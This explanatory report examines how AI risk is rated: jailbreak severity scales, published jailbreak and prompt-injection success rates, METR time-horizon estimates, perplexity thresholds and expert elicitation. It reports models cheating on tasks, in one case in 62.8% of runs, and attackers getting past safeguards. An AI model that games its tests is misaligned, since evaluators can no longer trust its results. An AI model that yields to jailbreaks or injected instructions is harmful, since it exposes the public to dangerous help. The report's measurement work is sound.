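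Because H is an average, the profile can still hide one exceptionally dangerous answer among many milder ones. Adding the highest severity score would be easy, though someone would need to check that it was not a grading error. The profile also does not rank models, because its four numbers are in different units. Each reader has to decide which numbers matter most. A company offering a chatbot to the public might care most about RR, and a biosecurity agency about D and H.

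### Jailbreak ratings with floors and ceilings

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Assessors give each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, for factors such as how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the trick works and how easy it is to use, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026). The score for capability gain also sets the minimum and maximum for the overall rating.

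In a hypothetical version of the rule, the overall rating is the average of the four scores, rounded to a whole number, but it must stay within one point of the score for capability gain. One jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain and 0 on everything else. Its average rounds to 1, and the limit raises it to 2. Another scores 0 for capability gain and 3 on everything else. Its average rounds to 2, and the limit lowers it to 1. Without the limit, the second jailbreak would rank above the first, even though it adds nothing to what attackers can already do.

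Averaging levels lets mild scores cancel out a severe one, and the floor prevents this. But the floor also makes the rating depend much more on a single judgement, since a mistake about capability gain moves both limits. The Forum is taking comments on its draft until 21 December. Before anyone relies on the rating, it would be worth having several assessors score the same jailbreaks independently, with enough severe cases to show whether they agree at the top of the scale.

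An earlier draft by Anthropic has five Cyber Jailbreak Severity levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and how easily an attacker could find the technique. The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower.

Adding scores makes sense on such a scale because it amounts to multiplying the factors behind them. This fails when a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, because the product is then zero, which no sum of points can express. Anthropic therefore assigns CJS-0 to any jailbreak with a capability gain of zero, whatever its other scores.

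Letting assessors raise a level preserves information about extreme outputs that an average would hide. Anthropic would allow it when a single output is severe enough to need a response by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. Since assessors can only move the level upwards, their mistakes will tend to exaggerate danger and use up time on minor problems.

"Several times" is still vague. CJS-4 is 27 times as serious as CJS-1 if each step means three times the danger, but 1,000 times as serious if each step means ten times. Anyone using the scale to estimate losses would need to know the multiplier.

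Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time, so a level can fall without any change in the model. It gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been a real gain for an attacker in December 2021, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour gets CJS-0. OpenAI's biology threshold uses a baseline fixed at 2021, so newer tools don't lower a model's level. In both cases, readers need to know the date of the baseline.

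### Published rates

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models. Gray Swan gives most results as percentages without assigning a level, so readers can choose their own cut points.

Attackers seeking help with chemical weapons got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in 1.4% of attempts and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 5.7%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 tries for a 50% chance of success with the first model and about 12 with the second. The true numbers of tries are probably lower, since iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

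The percentages do not all cover the same number of attempts. iAfrica reports that attackers using prompt injection, which hides instructions in material that a model reads, compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Attackers seeking help with biological weapons got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards 2.9% of the time in a single attempt, which would be about 36% over 15 independent attempts.

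An average rate also depends on who is attacking. In Gray Swan's public contests, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A company worried about skilled attackers would want the success rate for that group, which must be higher than 2.8%.

Most public data on model safety comes from developers, so an outside source is useful in itself. But Gray Swan (2026) also does private testing for AI companies, and it developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, a chipmaker that also makes models. It says it pays for its public evaluations, controls the findings and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also published a very poor result for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, against which prompt injection succeeded 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers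 cannot train on them, which also prevents outsiders from checking them. Like AILuminate's grades, a rate of successful attacks leaves out how severe the resulting answers were.

A precise number can be less reliable than a coarse level. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR called none of these figures robust.

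In working time, the estimates range from a day and a half to nearly seven weeks. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours" might take the decimal as a sign of accuracy. "Longer than a working day" would have been coarser but better, because it is true of all three estimates. METR avoided the problem by publishing all three and explaining why they differ, which is safer for readers to use than any single estimate.

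Models differ widely in how often they cheat. iAfrica reports that on Gray Swan's test of ordinary tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. For a model that cheats as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the level it gets could depend on how cheating is scored.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI's plan for developers to agree on successive thresholds requires a measure. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose using perplexity alongside other evaluations. They published it on 30 November 2026, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), eight days after OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for the measure in an essay.

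Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen and, at each point, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If the passage has N tokens and the model gives them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A lower value means better predictions. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these values use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%, and the recent model gave it 47%.

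Perplexity changes continuously, so it could show movement during months when a model's level stays the same. It has no top category, although it does have a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Pachocki expects further powerful abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He would like developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can monitor their models better, but he did not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

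The main objection is that values from different laboratories are hard to compare. Pachocki lists this first among the weaknesses of his proposal, and PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief agrees. One reason is that developers divide text into tokens differently. In an invented example, two models each have negative log probabilities that add up to 200 over the same 1,000-character passage. One developer splits the passage into 250 tokens, for an average of 0.80 per token, and the other splits it into 200, for an average of 1.00. The models predict the passage equally well, but only one would be past a threshold of 0.90.

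Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct this, giving 0.2 for both, but it would not correct for differences in the models' training data. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, which favours models trained on plenty of code, and outsiders cannot repeat the test. A public set of test passages would let them repeat it, but developers could train on those passages.

Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements made after the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Step-by-step reasoning made models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values although they came out almost three years apart. A threshold based on perplexity alone would have given no warning that, by the end of that period, GPT-5.2-Codex could pass 8 of OpenAI's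 15 simulated network attacks.

A perplexity value also doesn't correspond to a known danger. Pachocki stresses that nobody could tell in advance which abilities would appear at which perplexity, and he expects equal reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor. Developers might use perplexity as a signal to test again, but a hospital could not use it to decide how much to spend on its defences.

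### From test scores to the probability of harm

Most readers want to know how likely a model is to cause harm and how much, but test scores do not measure this. Specialists can use test results to estimate probabilities, a method called expert elicitation (which is different from eliciting a model's abilities).

It starts with a scenario divided into steps. The organisers show each expert the model's test results, for instance the hardest hacking task it can solve, and ask how likely an attacker would be to complete each step with the model and without it. Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. One expert's answers might look like this (all figures are invented):

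| Step | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network | 50% | 60% |
| Take control of it | 20% | 50% |
| Shut down operations | 10% | 20% |
| All three | 1% | 6% |

If attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success costs $50 million, the model raises the expected annual loss by $50 million, from $10 million to $60 million. If experts give estimates for several levels of test performance, a developer can look up the estimate for its next model without consulting them again.

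The result keeps likelihood and severity separate from capability, which a level such as High cannot do. It also depends on many guesses, whose errors can multiply. If an expert's three estimates are each double the correct value, the total probability will be eight times too high.

Experts may also disagree widely, and how an analyst combines their answers can change the decision. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of an incident at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 20%. The median is 1% and the mean is 4.7%. The company in the earlier example, which should buy safeguards if the chance is above 2.2%, would buy them if it saw the mean but not the median. About 85% of the mean comes from one expert, who may be badly wrong or may be the only one who understands the worst case. Publishing all five answers, with the reasons for the highest, would let readers examine that expert's estimate.

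The evidence that people can make useful estimates of this kind does not cover AI catastrophes. The superforecasters studied by Friedman and colleagues made good use of fine probabilities, but on political questions whose answers were soon known. The experts in the FUSE study agreed well about severity, but they were grading existing answers. Predicting what a criminal group will manage next year is harder. The estimates are probably most useful for showing where experts disagree and which steps matter most.

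### Tern, reported twice

The invented developer in the first example published two words about its model, "Tern: High". Using the same test results, it could have published this instead:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level | High |
| Probability of the adjacent levels | Critical 36%, Moderate under 1% |
| Worst credible result | Completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten runs; the true rate could be as high as 45% |
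| Elicitation effort | One engineer for three days, with 20 million tokens per run |
| Distance to the next threshold | 0.6 steps (Tern's mean is 15.4, and Critical starts above 16) |
| Expiry date | Two months after testing, or sooner if Tern gets new tools |

The estimate of roughly 36% for the chance that Tern's true mean is above 16 comes from the spread of the ten runs. It assumes that the errors follow a bell curve, with a standard error of about 1.7 steps for the mean. The estimate is only approximate because one run of 30 steps accounts for most of the spread. It also reflects only chance variation in those ten runs. Better elicitation might well raise the mean, so a careful developer would present 36% as a minimum.

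The expiry date assumes that better tools will let people get about 0.2 more steps out of Tern each month. At that rate, Tern would pass 16 steps in three months, so the developer should test it again before then.

The hospital's head of security uses a 30% success rate as her threshold for round-the-clock monitoring. She can't decide from a rating of "High". The longer version gives a success rate of 10% that could be as high as 45%, so she knows the tests haven't settled her question and can ask for more. If Tern failed to complete the attack in all 30 of a further set of runs, the upper limit would fall to about 13% and she could reasonably wait.

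The longer version would also put pressure on the developer. A company that has published a 36% chance of Critical can hardly claim to have ruled it out, and under a precautionary rule like OpenAI's it would have to treat Tern as Critical. That pressure is a good reason to require the figure, but it is also likely to make developers resist publishing it or choose assumptions that make it smaller.

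The evidence for these additions varies in strength. Experiments with readers support printing numbers beside words, and forecasting data show that skilled forecasters' probabilities become less accurate when rounded, but neither involved AI ratings. AISI's tests, in which a model was still improving at 100 million tokens, show that elicitation effort changes results. The closest evidence for including the worst credible result is Jones and colleagues' method for forecasting rare harmful answers, which they tested on prompts, not on simulated attacks like Tern's. The case for including the distance to the next threshold and the expiry date rests on reasoning alone.

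Researchers could test this directly and cheaply. They could give security staff at hospitals and banks reports on a set of invented models, with half the staff getting the short version and half the long one, and compare the losses that follow from their choices. They could also time each group, since the long version doesn't help people who don't read it.
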